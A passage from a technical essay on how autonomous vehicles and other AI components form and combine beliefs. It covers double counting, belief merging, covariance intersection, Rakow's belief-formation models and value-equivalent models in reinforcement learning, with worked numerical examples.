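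Feedback makes the error grow. If both trackers adopt the average and its reported variance of 2 as their new estimates, and the program combines these again, it reports a variance of 1, and then 0.5 in the next round. After ten rounds the reported standard deviation is about 6 centimetres, although there have been no new measurements and the true standard deviation is still 2 metres.

The same thing can happen with yes-or-no reports. In the earlier example of a camera that reports "blue" for 90% of blue objects and 20% of red ones, one such report raised the credence in blue from 0.3 to 0.66. A second camera with the same accuracy and independent errors would raise it to

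(0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.90

If the second report comes from a copy of the same program processing the same image, it adds no evidence, and the credence should stay at 0.66. Neither program can detect this from its own output, so setting the credence correctly requires knowing how the two reports were produced.

Double counting differs from the voting problem because the combined estimate obeys the probability rules, though it is too confident for the evidence. Whether the system is also incoherent depends on what counts as its belief. In the distance example, the trackers and the averaging program all estimate the same distance, but each tracker's report implies a 6.7% chance that the other car is more than 3 metres closer than that, while the program's report implies 1.7%. These are two probabilities for the same event. If the steering used a tracker's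 figure and the brakes used the program's, it would be natural to attribute both credences to the car.

Rakow's systems have no credences, but they can still count evidence twice when they rule out realities. Suppose Ego stops considering a reality once two modules have reported against it. This protects Ego from a fault in a single module. But if both modules depend on the same camera, one dirty lens can make Ego rule out the actual reality.

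### Disagreement within a set of possible worlds

Rakow's model cannot represent every kind of incoherence that components might produce. This follows from her definition of belief, though she does not present it as a limitation. If Ego is certain of both "person" and "entering the lane", both are true in every reality in its belief, and so is their conjunction. Ego therefore can't hold the majority's three verdicts together. In List and Pettit's terms, its beliefs are always consistent and deductively closed, but they need not be complete, because Ego can leave a question open.

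This guarantee requires a belief to contain at least one reality, and Rakow's notation implies that it does. If a belief contained no realities, there would be no exception to any statement, so Ego would count as certain of every statement and of its negation. For the same reason, every strategy would be dominant and decisive in such a belief under Rakow's 2022 definitions. Any action would then be a best action, so any choice Ego made would satisfy choice rationality.

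Disagreement between components must therefore appear in Ego's belief as uncertainty, unless something settles it first. Rakow writes that a belief with several realities can "encode even contradictory information". Suppose the three perception modules supply the information for such a belief. Each is certain about both basic questions and so leaves only one possibility:

| | Entering the lane | Not entering the lane |
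|---|---|---|
| Person | Module 1 | Module 2 |
| Not a person | Module 3 | No module |

If Ego keeps every possibility that at least one module allows, it keeps three of the four and is certain only that the object is a person or is entering the lane, or both. If it keeps only the possibilities that all the modules allow, none remain. A majority vote on each possibility also leaves none, because no two modules allow the same possibility. Voting on statements instead produces a combination that is true in none of the possibilities.

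List (2006), in *Which worlds are possible?*, shows that this difficulty is general. The members of a group each judge which worlds are possible, and each allows at least one world and excludes at least one. The group wants a collective judgment with the same two properties. List proves that no rule can always provide one if there are more than two worlds and the rule meets these conditions:

- Unanimity: if all members make the same judgment, the group adopts it.
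- Independence: whether the group allows a world depends only on which members allow that world.
- Non-dictatorship: no member's judgment always becomes the group's judgment.

Some rules allow a world whenever at least t members do. With n members and k worlds, such a rule always allows at least one world only if t is below n/k + 1, and always excludes at least one only if t is above n(k − 1)/k. With three modules and four worlds, guaranteeing both would require a threshold below 1.75 and above 2.25, which is impossible. A threshold of one guarantees only that some world is allowed, a threshold of three guarantees only that some world is excluded, and a threshold of two, a majority, guarantees neither.

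Rakow's definition of belief does not require Ego to exclude any possibility, so Ego could always keep every possibility that at least one module allows. But if fog then blinds one sensor and its module rules nothing out, Ego's belief contains every possibility, however much the other modules rule out, and Ego is more likely to be undecided about what to do. Rakow's model allows such beliefs, but a system that forms them does not meet her 2022 definition of an autonomous-decisive system. For Ego to meet that definition, something may have to settle the modules' disagreement before Ego forms its belief.

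Treating disagreement as uncertainty can also hide why Ego is uncertain. Ego may be unsure whether the other car is red or blue because its only colour sensor gives no reading, or because one sensor reports red and another reports blue. Its belief can contain the same two realities in both cases. An engineer might want Ego to react differently to conflicting reports, since they are a sign that a sensor is broken. An autonomous decision depends only on the latest belief, so it cannot reflect this difference unless the belief includes it. Rakow's realities can contain statements about sensor readings, so engineers could give Ego beliefs in which one sensor or the other is faulty, but they would have to plan for this.

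The guarantee of consistency is also limited to the logical form of statements. No world can make "red" both true and false. But "red" and "blue" are separate labels in Rakow's model, and she allows Ego to believe in states with combinations of labels that never occur in the design-time world. If the engineers include a state with both labels among the possible beliefs, Ego can believe that a car is both red and blue.

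The voting problem can return if the engineers treat "person entering the lane" as a basic statement instead of defining it as the conjunction of the other two. A state can then have the labels "person" and "entering the lane" without the label "person entering the lane", and Ego can believe exactly what the majority concluded. The engineers can exclude such states by omitting them from the stock or by adding a statement to the knowledge base that links the three labels.

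Apart from such cases, Ego's beliefs in Rakow's model must be consistent at any single time, but they need not fit the evidence or what Ego believed before. Rakow sketches a language for partly restoring the link to earlier beliefs. It could express, for instance, that Ego keeps believing that a car has always been blue until it believes that the car has always been red. The model needs no such extra rule to make a single belief consistent, because its definition of belief already ensures this.

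The argument from components would also support giving up that consistency. If nothing in a system ensures that its belief is rational, there may also be nothing to ensure that its components' verdicts can all be true together. A model could allow for this by giving each component its own set of realities. But Ego would then have several beliefs, and an action that was best according to one might be disastrous according to another. Rakow defines a best action by reference to a single belief in which Ego can simulate its options, so without one, the rule "choose what is best by your current belief" would no longer determine what Ego should do.

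## Securing coherence across components, or acting without it

When components disagree, engineers can merge the components' verdicts into one belief, combine numerical estimates cautiously, give each component its own question, or restrict how the car's beliefs may change. They can also leave the disagreement in place and let the car act on one part of its beliefs at a time.

### Merging verdicts

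Belief merging, like belief revision, restores consistency by changing as little as possible. According to *Compositional Belief Update* (2014), revision starts with one set of beliefs and a new sentence, while merging combines several sets into the best single one. Revision suits a car that learns that a supposed pedestrian is a signpost, and merging suits perception modules that report at the same moment when none has priority.

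A common way to merge beliefs from several sources is to find the possible worlds closest to what the sources believe. *A Forgetting-based Approach to Merging Knowledge Bases* (2013) defines the distance between two worlds as the number of basic statements on which they differ. A merging program can add up each world's distances from all the sources and keep the worlds with the smallest total. If engineers supply a constraint, the program considers only worlds that satisfy it.

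In the voting example, three perception modules gave majority verdicts that could not all be true. With "person" and "entering the lane" as the basic statements, their distances from each world are:

| Possible world | Module 1: person, entering | Module 2: person, not entering | Module 3: not a person, entering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, entering | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Person, not entering | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
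| Not a person, entering | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Not a person, not entering | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The merged belief is that a person is entering the lane, so the car brakes. List and Pettit's theorem does not rule out this method, because it does not satisfy systematicity. Its result for "person entering the lane" depends on the modules' answers to the other two questions.

The car is now certain of something that two of the three modules rejected. It would be just as certain if all three had accepted it, because the merged belief doesn't include how the modules voted.

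The result also depends on which statements count as basic. Suppose the engineers make "person entering the lane" a third basic statement and add a constraint that links it to the other two. The first three worlds then tie with a total of 4, and the last has 5. The merged belief is now only that the object is a person or is entering the lane, or both. It no longer settles whether a person is entering the lane, even though the modules' judgments are the same as before.

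Merging guarantees a consistent result, and if the sources do not contradict each other, the result combines everything they believe. *A Principled Analysis of Merging Operations in Possibilistic Logic* (2013) lists both properties among the basic conditions on a merging method. Such conditions still allow many different methods. *Belief merging within fragments of propositional logic* (2014) reports that ranking worlds by the sum of their distances from the sources satisfies a standard list of nine conditions, but so does ranking them by their largest distance from any source and using the next largest to break ties.

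These two rules can give very different results. Suppose nine modules are certain that a person is entering the lane, and a tenth is certain that the object is neither a person nor entering. Adding the distances favours the nine. The largest-distance rule selects worlds that differ from each module's judgements on only one statement, so its result is that exactly one of "person" and "entering the lane" is true. All ten modules reject this result, which makes the car certain that no person is entering its lane.

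Adding the distances has a different weakness, since it counts copies of a module as extra sources. With three copies of Module 2, "person, entering" totals 4 and "person, not entering" totals 3, so the car concludes that the person is staying out of the lane. This is double counting with yes-or-no verdicts. In this example, the largest-distance rule keeps the original answer however many copies of Module 2 there are.

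*On the semantics of merging* distinguishes the two rules by their aims. Majority merging follows the opinion that most sources hold, while arbitration is meant to take account of as many differing opinions as possible. An engineer with independent sensors has good reason to prefer majority merging, but that rule is risky when several modules run the same program.

Merging also requires a program that can read all the components' beliefs in a shared vocabulary. Rakow argued that a real system may have no such program, so merging means adding one.

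### Combining estimates with unknown correlation

For numerical estimates, the problem was overconfidence. When a program averaged two trackers' distance estimates, each with a variance of 4, it reported a variance of 2 because it wrongly assumed that their errors were independent. Engineers could correct this if they knew how the errors were correlated, but they often don't. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives combining separate trackers' results and reusing maps as examples of cases where the correlation is unknown.

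Covariance intersection is a method for such cases. It takes two estimates, x₁ and x₂, their reported variances, V₁ and V₂, and a weight w between 0 and 1. It returns a combined estimate x with variance V:

1/V = w/V₁ + (1 − w)/V₂

x = V × (w × x₁/V₁ + (1 − w) × x₂/V₂)

For the two trackers, 1/V = w/4 + (1 − w)/4 = 1/4, so V is 4 whatever the weight. With a weight of one half, x is still the ordinary average, but the program no longer reports it as more precise than either tracker's estimate. The true variance of the average cannot exceed 4, so the reported variance is never too small. If the trackers adopt the result and the program combines their estimates again, the reported variance stays at 4 instead of shrinking with every round.

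*State Estimation* (2026) notes that this guarantee holds for any choice of weight. But it requires each source's reported variance to be at least as large as its true variance, as *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) explains. If a tracker reports a variance of 4 when the true variance is 9, covariance intersection can produce an estimate that also understates its variance.

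The formula for V also does not depend on how far apart the estimates are. Suppose one tracker reports 20 metres and the other 40, both with a variance of 4. The method returns 30 metres, again with a variance of 4. But the difference between two errors with that variance has a standard deviation of at most 4 metres, so a gap of 20 metres almost certainly means that a tracker is faulty or that they are following different cars. The engineers need a separate check to detect this.

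The guarantee leads to excessive caution when the sources are independent. With a variance of 4, the car's 3-metre margin for errors in the estimated distance is too small 6.7% of the time. If the trackers' errors are independent, a margin of about 2.1 metres would carry the same risk, but a car that relies on covariance intersection cannot use the smaller margin.

For a single quantity, the method can never report a smaller variance than the better source does. It is more useful when sources are good at different things. In an invented example, a radar measures another car's position precisely along the road but poorly across it, and a camera does the reverse:

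| Source of the estimate | Variance along the road | Variance across the road |
|---|---|---|
| Radar alone | 1 | 16 |
| Camera alone | 16 | 1 |
| Covariance intersection, equal weights | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| Combination that assumes independence | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Covariance intersection gives the car a fairly good estimate in both directions, but its variances are twice what independent errors would justify. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) describes such a gap as the result of not knowing the correlation, and as a reason to measure it. Engineers often know part of the correlation structure, for instance that two trackers share one source of noise. *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (Ajgl and Straka, 2024) describes methods for unknown correlation as mature, but methods for partly known correlation as an active area of research.

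### Giving each component its own question

Components cannot contradict each other if no two of them answer the same question. Smith, Barons and Leonelli (2015), in *Coherent Frameworks for Statistical Inference serving Integrating Decision Support Systems*, develop this idea for panels of human experts who advise a government. One of their examples is RODOS, a European nuclear emergency system developed after the Chernobyl disaster. Its modules passed each other a single set of average predictions and effectively ignored the uncertainty in them. Smith and colleagues wanted the panels to exchange probabilities instead, in a way that would make the combined result coherent.

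The same division of labour would work in a car. Suppose an object detector gives a probability of 0.7 that an object is a person. A motion predictor gives a probability of 0.2 that it will enter the lane if it is a person, and 0.1 if it is not. Multiplication gives a complete set of credences:

| | Will enter the lane | Will not enter the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Not a person | 0.03 | 0.27 |

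These credences obey the probability rules, and would do so whatever probabilities the two components supplied. But the engineers have to choose the questions in advance. If the motion predictor had given only the overall probability of entering the lane, 0.17, the probability of a person entering could be anything from 0 to 0.17.

Smith and colleagues require all the panels to agree on the available policies, the type of utility function and the way the variables depend on each other. They then give four conditions under which the panels can keep updating their probabilities separately as new evidence comes in:

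- Delegable: the evidence that all panels share, together with each panel's evidence on its own subject, includes everything relevant that the system has admitted.
- Separately informed: a panel's own evidence says nothing further about the other panels' subjects.
- Cutting: once a panel has used the shared evidence and its own, no other panel has evidence that would change its conclusions.
- Commonly separated: given only the shared evidence, the unknown quantities in different panels' subjects are independent.

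If these conditions hold and the panels supply enough information to calculate expected utilities, a single imaginary decision maker can adopt all the panels' probabilities as her own and be coherent. For new data x, Smith and colleagues express the requirement as a condition on the likelihood, which measures how well different values of the unknown quantities θ explain the data. It must split into one factor for each panel:

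l(θ | x) = l₁(θ₁ | x) × l₂(θ₂ | x) × … × lₘ(θₘ | x)

Combining separate estimates can go wrong even with simple data. In an example based on one from Smith and colleagues, one panel estimates how often food is contaminated, and another estimates how often quality control fails. The public is exposed when both happen. In a sample of 100 items, each problem occurs 50 times, but both occur together only 5 times. If each panel sees only its own total, each estimates a probability of 0.5, and the system multiplies these to get a 0.25 probability of exposure. Smith and colleagues say that someone who saw all the data would put it at about 0.05.

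The figure of 0.05 is correct only if one drops an assumption the panels share, that contamination and control failures occur independently once their probabilities are known. Under that assumption only the two totals matter, so someone who saw the whole table would still arrive at 0.25. The mistake is therefore in the structure the panels agreed on. Each panel has estimated its own probability well, and neither can discover the mistake from its own total. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that cases where the components perform well but the data contradict the structure are a challenging problem.

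Suppose instead that the system receives only the number of exposures, 5 out of 100. This is useful evidence, but it connects the two subjects. If contamination is common, quality control must be working well, and if control often fails, contamination must be rare. Once the panels use this number, they can no longer update separately. Smith and colleagues therefore want the panels to agree on rules about which evidence to admit, and the rules may exclude informative data to keep the subjects separate. The combined belief is coherent but does not use everything the panels know.

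A car can easily break these conditions. A picture of a figure leaning towards the road is evidence both that the figure is a person and that it is about to move, so the picture's likelihood may not split into a factor for the detector and a factor for the predictor. The detector and the reflection filter that kept correcting each other also fit the conditions badly, because each depends on the other's latest result. Human experts can agree to defer to each other. In *A decision support system for addressing food security in the UK* (2020), which applies the framework, each panel adopts the other panels' models on their subjects. In a car, the engineers have to build this deference into the connections between components.

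### Requirements on a sequence of beliefs

Beliefs in Rakow's model can still change erratically, and the language of the knowledge base cannot prevent this. Rakow therefore sketches an extension called LTBLTL, whose formulas describe an infinite sequence of beliefs. Her example about a car's colour can be written as:

K□blue U K□red

K□blue means that Ego is certain that Other is blue from the start of the manoeuvre and stays blue. U means "until". The formula is true of a sequence if some belief in it satisfies K□red and every earlier belief satisfies K□blue. The symbol □ describes what happens over time inside the realities that Ego believes in, while U describes how Ego's own belief changes. Rakow adds that Ego's first belief must satisfy K□blue. Some possible sequences then come out as follows:

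| What Ego believes about Other's colour | Meets the requirement? |
|---|---|
| Blue at first, then red for ever | Yes |
| Blue at first, then red, then blue and red in turn | Yes |
| Blue for ever | No |
| Red for ever | No |

The second and third rows show how hard it is to write a good requirement. The formula does not constrain Ego's beliefs after its first change of mind, so Ego could then switch back and forth endlessly. The formula also forbids Ego to keep believing forever that a car is blue, even if the car is blue, because "until" requires the change to happen eventually. An engineer would have to allow "blue for ever" as an alternative and add a rule for the period after the change. Rakow's brief definition would also need a small extension to allow several "until" formulas to be combined into a longer one.

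The formula does not mention evidence either. An engineer might want Ego to change its belief only after a new sensor reading. LTBLTL formulas refer only to the content of beliefs, so they could express this requirement only if Ego's beliefs included a record of its readings.

Rakow also proposes two broader kinds of requirement. Under a robustness requirement, the way Ego forms beliefs would have to tolerate a given rate of misclassified objects. Her model has no probabilities, so one could state this rate as a limit on the number of errors, with the adversarial environment free to choose when they occur.

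In the two-car example, Ego gets one colour reading at (1,1) and another at (2,1) before deciding whether to turn. Suppose either reading may be false, but not both. "Red" followed by "blue" could then come from a hasty red car or a slow blue one. The belief formation function has to return the same belief in both cases, so no function could make Ego turn for every hasty car and drive on for every slow one. With a third reading before the junction and still at most one error, Ego could trust the majority. Engineers who examined this requirement early would therefore learn that they need another observation.

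A stability requirement could say that Ego replans rarely and that any replanning starts early enough, since even a single change of plan can come too late. When the sensor swapped colours only at a distance, Ego corrected its belief at (2,1), just in time to decide about the turn. Requiring Ego to settle its plan one move earlier would rule out this arrangement, although it is safe in the model. The extra move could be worth having on a real road, where braking and steering take time.

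Rakow leaves these requirements to future work, along with questions such as how much timing error a belief formation function can tolerate and how far the real world may differ from the design-time world. It seems possible to include LTBLTL requirements in her search for a successful function, because her algorithm already treats the choice of a belief as a move in a game, and each belief in the finite stock either satisfies a formula such as K□blue or does not. The requirements could become extra goals in that game, but they might exclude the only functions that succeed with the planned sensors.

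### Acting on one part of the beliefs at a time

An agent may also be able to act well without overall coherence. On a view philosophers call fragmentation, an agent's beliefs can consist of several coherent parts that become active in different situations. The agent chooses the action that is best according to whichever part is active.

This is one way to describe the driver whose credence was 0.04 in a fallen tree and 0.90 in a clear road. One part of her beliefs gives the tree a probability of 0.04 and a clear road 0.96. Another gives them 0.10 and 0.90. The first part is active when she thinks about the tree, and the second when she thinks about the clear road. Each choice is best according to a coherent set of beliefs, so choice rationality has a definite meaning again.

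The same rule would let Ego keep a separate set of realities for each component and simulate its options in only one set at a time. No program would have to reconcile the components, and each component could keep its information in the form that suits its task. For instance, the lane-keeping program could use the stored map while the emergency brake used the radar.

But something has to select the active part, and the decision rule doesn't cover that selection. If Ego chooses between its camera and its radar by considering which is more reliable in the current light, it needs beliefs about the light and both sensors. If those beliefs belong to one of the parts, Ego must first select that part. If Ego instead follows a fixed rule, such as "use the radar after sunset", it needs no further beliefs, but the quality of its choices depends on a rule it doesn't evaluate.

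The difficulty is less serious for Rakow's model than for an account of rational people. If the selection depends only on the observed history and the knowledge base, it can be part of the belief formation function. The function then returns the active component's belief, and Ego chooses what is best according to that belief. In the model, a fragmented Ego is a system whose belief changes when another component becomes active. Allowing this is an advantage of leaving belief formation unrestricted, but it also means that a fragmented Ego can have all the problems of unstable beliefs, including those of the robot that moved back and forth and never reached its charging station.

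Choices that are each best according to the active part of an agent's beliefs can be bad together. Suppose one part gives rain a probability of 0.6 and dry weather 0.4, while another gives rain 0.4 and dry weather 0.6. If the agent buys a bet on rain when the first part is active and a bet on dry weather when the second is, it accepts the same Dutch book as an agent whose credences are incoherent at a single time.

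Rakow's definitions no longer fit if two parts are active at once. For example, a car's steering program might believe that the oncoming car is hasty, while its braking program believes that the oncoming car is slow. The steering program starts the turn, and the braking program then stops the car in the other lane. Neither belief supports this combination, because a car that was sure of "hasty" would complete the turn and one that was sure of "slow" would not begin it. The engineers can avoid the problem by letting one part control both steering and brakes until the manoeuvre is over, but they then have to decide which part.

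## When inaccurate beliefs still lead to the right action

A belief can be badly wrong without making any difference to what an agent does. Suppose braking costs a driver 1 and a collision costs her 10. If p is the probability of an obstacle, driving on has an expected cost of 10p, so braking is best whenever p is above 0.1. Her belief may differ from the probability that her evidence supports:

| Evidence supports | She believes | She | Expected cost | Cost of the best action |
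|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.9 | Brakes | 1 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | Drives on | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | Drives on | 4 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.3 | Brakes | 1 | 0.2 |

In the top row, her belief is off by 0.5 and she loses nothing. In the next row, it is off by only 0.1, but her expected cost rises by half. An error matters only if it puts her belief on the wrong side of the threshold. The extra cost is then the difference between 10p and 1, however far off her belief is.

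Her large error is harmless only because she always faces the same decision. Suppose instead that the cost of braking varies from day to day and is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 10. The threshold then varies between 0 and 1. If she believes q when the evidence supports p, she chooses wrongly on the days when the threshold lies between p and q, and her average extra cost is

5 × (q − p)²

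Believing 0.9 instead of 0.4 now lowers her average payoff by 1.25, while believing 0.05 instead of 0.15 lowers it by only 0.05. So an agent with many different decisions has a reason to be accurate that an agent with one fixed task may lack.

### False beliefs that cancel out

Rakow's systems can also be wrong at no cost. Ego, the car with the sensor that always swaps red and blue, turned in front of slow cars because it trusted the sensor and was certain that red cars are hasty. Rakow describes another way for a car with the same sensor to form beliefs. Ego is wrong about the other car's colour the whole time, yet it drives as well as if it knew the truth. This works because Ego also has a false picture of what the colours mean. In the worlds it imagines, it should not turn in front of a red car, whereas in the design-time world red cars are the ones that leave room for the turn. In simplified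 form:

| Other really is | Ego believes it is | Ego expects such a car to be | Ego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue and slow | Red | Slow | Drives on |
| Red and hasty | Blue | Hasty | Turns |

The two errors cancel, so correcting only one would do harm. If Ego learned that red cars are hasty but still had the colours wrong, it would go back to turning in front of slow cars.

Rakow concedes that such beliefs may seem "degenerate", and in her version they also change abruptly from one move to the next. She accepts them because they save resources.

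### Searching for beliefs that work

Rakow's main theorem is that an algorithm can either construct a suitable belief formation function or establish that none exists. The algorithm works on the copy of the design-time world in which a strategy picks beliefs instead of actions, so any strategy in the copy is a belief formation function. It first determines which goals a strategy with access to the full truth can achieve, starting with the whole list and dropping the least important goal until some strategy succeeds. It then searches the copy for a strategy that achieves the same goals using only Ego's observations. If it finds none, no belief formation function that respects the knowledge base would let Ego succeed.

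With Ego's original goals, a function that always returns "Other is slow" is enough. Suppose instead that the engineers change the second goal to "make the turn if Other is hasty", which a well-informed strategy can guarantee. For the car whose sensor always swaps the colours, the search then has to tell the two cases apart:

| Readings so far | Other really is | Action needed | Belief that justifies it |
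|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Slow | Drive forward | Other is slow, or Other is hasty |
| Red, red | Slow | Drive on | Other is slow |
| Blue | Hasty | Drive forward | Other is slow, or Other is hasty |
| Blue, blue | Hasty | Turn | Other is hasty |

The algorithm selects beliefs for the actions they justify and never checks whether the readings support them. After the first reading, it may assign a true belief or a false one, because driving forward is the best action under either.

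The search succeeds even if the knowledge base contains the false statement that a car is hasty exactly when the sensor reports red. After two readings of blue, the function can return a belief in which the sensor reported red and Other is hasty. That belief satisfies the knowledge base, and the model does not require Ego to believe its own readings. The trusting Ego therefore failed because of its belief formation function, since another function would have worked with the same sensor and knowledge base.

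This construction blurs the line between autonomous and automatic decisions. Earlier, an engineer repaired the car's behaviour with a rule that reversed its choices, and its decisions counted as automatic. Here the engineer reverses the car's beliefs instead, and its decisions count as autonomous even though it drives exactly the same way.

Any successful rule based on Ego's observations can be converted in the same way, provided that for each action the rule prescribes, the stock contains a permitted belief that makes that action uniquely best. When the stock is rich and the knowledge base is weak, requiring autonomous decisions therefore excludes very little behaviour. Rakow expects autonomous systems to have an advantage in new situations, but this advantage depends on how closely their model resembles the world, and the algorithm does not select for that resemblance.

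### What the algorithm assumes and costs

The algorithm has to try every belief and every action, so there must be finitely many of each. Rakow also assumes finitely many possible worlds and basic statements. Quantities such as speed can take only finitely many values, so engineers must round them. These assumptions suit a machine with limited memory, but the answer applies only to the beliefs and rounding that the engineers chose. It may change from "no" to "yes" if they add a belief.

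A successful autonomous system is certain to exist if Ego can observe everything, its beliefs reflect the design-time world exactly, and its knowledge base contains nothing false.

Rakow states that finding a winning strategy for goals in linear temporal logic is 2EXPTIME-complete. In the worst case, the time any algorithm needs grows like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where n measures the size of the problem. That expression is 256 for n = 3 and more than four billion for n = 5.

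The algorithm also repeats this search for every belief, first to determine how many goals are achievable and then to test each action. With five goals, four actions and a thousand beliefs, this could take up to 9,000 searches before the algorithm turns to the design-time world. A particular small problem may not reach the worst case, and Rakow intends the method for early design, when engineers work with simple, abstract models.

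### Two standards of success

Whether a function succeeds depends on the standard used to judge it. Rakow's standard in 2022 was the best strategy based on Ego's own observations, but in 2023 she changed it to the best strategy with access to the full truth.

The 2022 and 2023 standards differ if Ego has no colour sensor and its second goal is to turn if Other is hasty. Ego cannot tell the cars apart, and no strategy without a colour reading can guarantee more than driving on every time. A belief formation function that always returns "slow" therefore meets the 2022 standard. It fails the 2023 standard because a strategy with access to Other's type would achieve both goals.

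What engineers learn from a failure therefore depends on which standard Ego misses. If Ego falls short of the 2022 standard, it could have done better with the observations it had, so the problem lies in its possible beliefs or its knowledge base. If it meets that standard but falls short of the 2023 one, it needs better observations. Rakow later asked which observations and knowledge a system needs for its mission, and a comparison with full information makes sense for that question.

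### Preserving a difference or preserving its meaning

A false belief can still carry useful information, which is why the engineer's reversing rule worked for the Ego that trusted the swapped sensor. In Rakow's terms, a doxastic system is one that decides by its beliefs in any way at all. A belief formation function "conserves the relevant" for such a system if some strategy based on those beliefs does as well as a strategy based on the full truth. Ego's function meets this condition because the reversing rule is such a strategy.

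The content of Ego's beliefs doesn't matter for choosing the right action, as long as the sequence of beliefs differs whenever the right action differs. Ego could store the number 17 for slow cars and 23 for hasty ones, and a rule could still link each number to the right action.

For autonomous decisions, the function must return beliefs that differ in the right places and also lead Ego to choose the right actions when it simulates its options in them. Ego's trust in the swapped sensor fails this test. A function that conserves the relevant for autonomous decisions therefore also conserves it for doxastic systems, but one that conserves it for doxastic systems may not do so for autonomous decisions.

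Rakow adds that every autonomous strategy must succeed, because Ego itself decides between actions that it considers equally good. Suppose Ego believes that there are filling stations at the same distance on its left and right, but only the left one exists. One successful autonomous strategy, turning left, is not enough here because Ego's belief also justifies turning right.

Ties of this kind expose a gap in the 2022 proof sketch, which picks an action for each history of observations and then any belief that justifies the action. Two histories could get the same belief but need different actions, and a strategy based on beliefs cannot provide them. In the 2023 version, the search picks only the belief, and Ego may then take any action that the belief justifies.

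If engineers have already fixed how Ego forms its beliefs, they can test that function instead of searching for one. Rakow shows that an algorithm can do this when a finite list of patterns in the readings determines the belief. The algorithm lets Ego take every action that its current belief justifies and checks whether the goals hold in all the resulting runs.

Engineers can then look for what a system can do without. Rakow calls a combination of knowledge, observations and possible beliefs weakly relevant if it is sufficient for autonomous success and would not be if any part were removed. In her example, a system has to work out its average acceleration and can observe its position, its speed and the time. Rain distorts the position readings but not the speed readings, so speed and time are the only weakly relevant combination. If the system knows that it will not rain, position and time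 together with that knowledge are another. Knowledge about the weather can thus replace a speed sensor, as long as it is true.

### Estimates for a controller

Control engineers also separate estimation from choice. Under the separation principle, they can design the best estimator and the best controller independently in suitable problems and still get the best overall system, though the estimator does have to be a good one.

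A controller that tries to match an unknown quantity x with an action u is a simple case. Let the cost be (x − u)², and let m be the mean of x given the observations. Then

E[(x − u)²] = Var(x) + (m − u)²

The action u = m minimises the expected squared error, leaving only the variance. If the estimate is m + b and the controller uses it, the expected squared error rises by b². A steering program whose estimate of the lane's centre is 0.3 metres too far left adds 0.09 to its expected squared error, and a bias twice as large adds four times as much. Unlike the driver with one threshold, this controller does worse with any bias, however small.

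A controller can be wrong about some things and still choose the best action. With squared cost, the formula for the best action does not contain the variance, so a controller that greatly overestimates its own precision steers the same way as one that judges it realistically. When two trackers counted the same radar data repeatedly, their growing overconfidence was dangerous because the car used the reported variance to decide how much distance to keep. With squared cost and no safety margin, that overconfidence would have made no difference.

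The controller may not need an estimate of the world. It could instead use an information state, which is a summary of an agent's past observations and actions that is as useful for predicting future costs as the full record. For the car with the swapped sensor, its position and the latest reading are enough. The reading "red" then works as a signal to drive on, whatever Ego believes about colours.

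*Worst-Case Control and Learning Using Partial Observations Over an Infinite Time-Horizon* (2023) defines an approximate version that fits well with Rakow's approach, since it compares sets of possible outcomes instead of probabilities. Let m now be the agent's full record, σ(m) its summary, u an action, C the resulting cost and S′ the next summary. The summary qualifies with error ε if, for every record and action,

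H([C, S′ | m, u], [C, S′ | σ(m), u]) ≤ ε

Each square bracket contains the combinations of cost and next summary that are possible given what follows the bar. H is the Hausdorff distance, the greatest distance from any member of either set to the nearest member of the other. Ignoring the next summary, if the full record leaves costs of 1 and 2 possible and the summary also leaves 2.5 possible, the distance is 0.5.

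The condition does not require the summary to be true. An engineer can plan with the summary instead of the record, and *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) proves that the resulting loss in performance is bounded. This bound is more informative than a pass-or-fail test, but it does not help an engineer find a good summary. The paper leaves open how to construct one for particular applications, except by merging similar states. Its example of learning from experience is a toy problem.

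### Models that are right about value

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) develops a related idea for programs that learn from rewards. Such a program often learns a model of its surroundings and plans with it. It usually trains the model to predict what happens next as accurately as possible. Grimm and colleagues argue that a program with limited capacity should instead concentrate on modeling what it uses to plan.

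The planning consists of repeated Bellman updates. For a policy π, a state s and a function v that assigns a value to each state, the update is

T[v](s) = E[r + γ × v(s′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and γ is a discount on later rewards. Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

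A model can satisfy this and be wrong about every transition. Suppose an action really leads to state A or state B with equal probability, but the model predicts that it always leads to C. With no immediate reward and no discount, the updates for two different value functions are:

| Value function | A | B | C | Update with the true model | Update with the false model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
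| w | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The false model works as well as the true one for a program that only ever uses v, but it is useless for a program that also uses w.

Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models. If the true model is among the candidates, it always remains, and with enough policies and functions it is the only one left. For known rewards and a finite number of states and actions, they also give a limit on how much freedom remains:

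dimension ≤ |S| × (|S| × |A| − m × k)

|S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, m is the number of independent policies and k the number of independent functions. With ten states and two actions, a model of the transitions starts with 180 free dimensions. Two policies and five functions leave at most 100, and two policies and ten functions leave none.

They also show that the most accurate model may be the wrong one to learn. The model that best predicts the observed transitions is a compromise over all possible uses, so it may not be value-equivalent even when the program could represent a model that is.

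To test this, Grimm and colleagues trained models of both kinds on data from random actions, had a program plan with each, and measured how well it did in the real environment. They used three small tasks, two on grids and one that involved balancing a pole on a cart, and varied how complex the models could be. The value-equivalent models generally did better, especially on the grid tasks when the models had to be simple. For larger tasks, they point to earlier programs such as MuZero, which they interpret as learning a model through a form of value equivalence, though they call this a conjecture that ignores many details. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a follow-up, also emphasizes that such models can leave out aspects of the environment that are irrelevant to the task.

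Value equivalence is still a stricter requirement than choosing the right action. If the probability of an obstacle is 0.4, driving on has a value of −4. The driver who believes the probability is 0.9 calculates −9, so her model gives the wrong value even though it leads her to the right decision.

### When the task or the world changes

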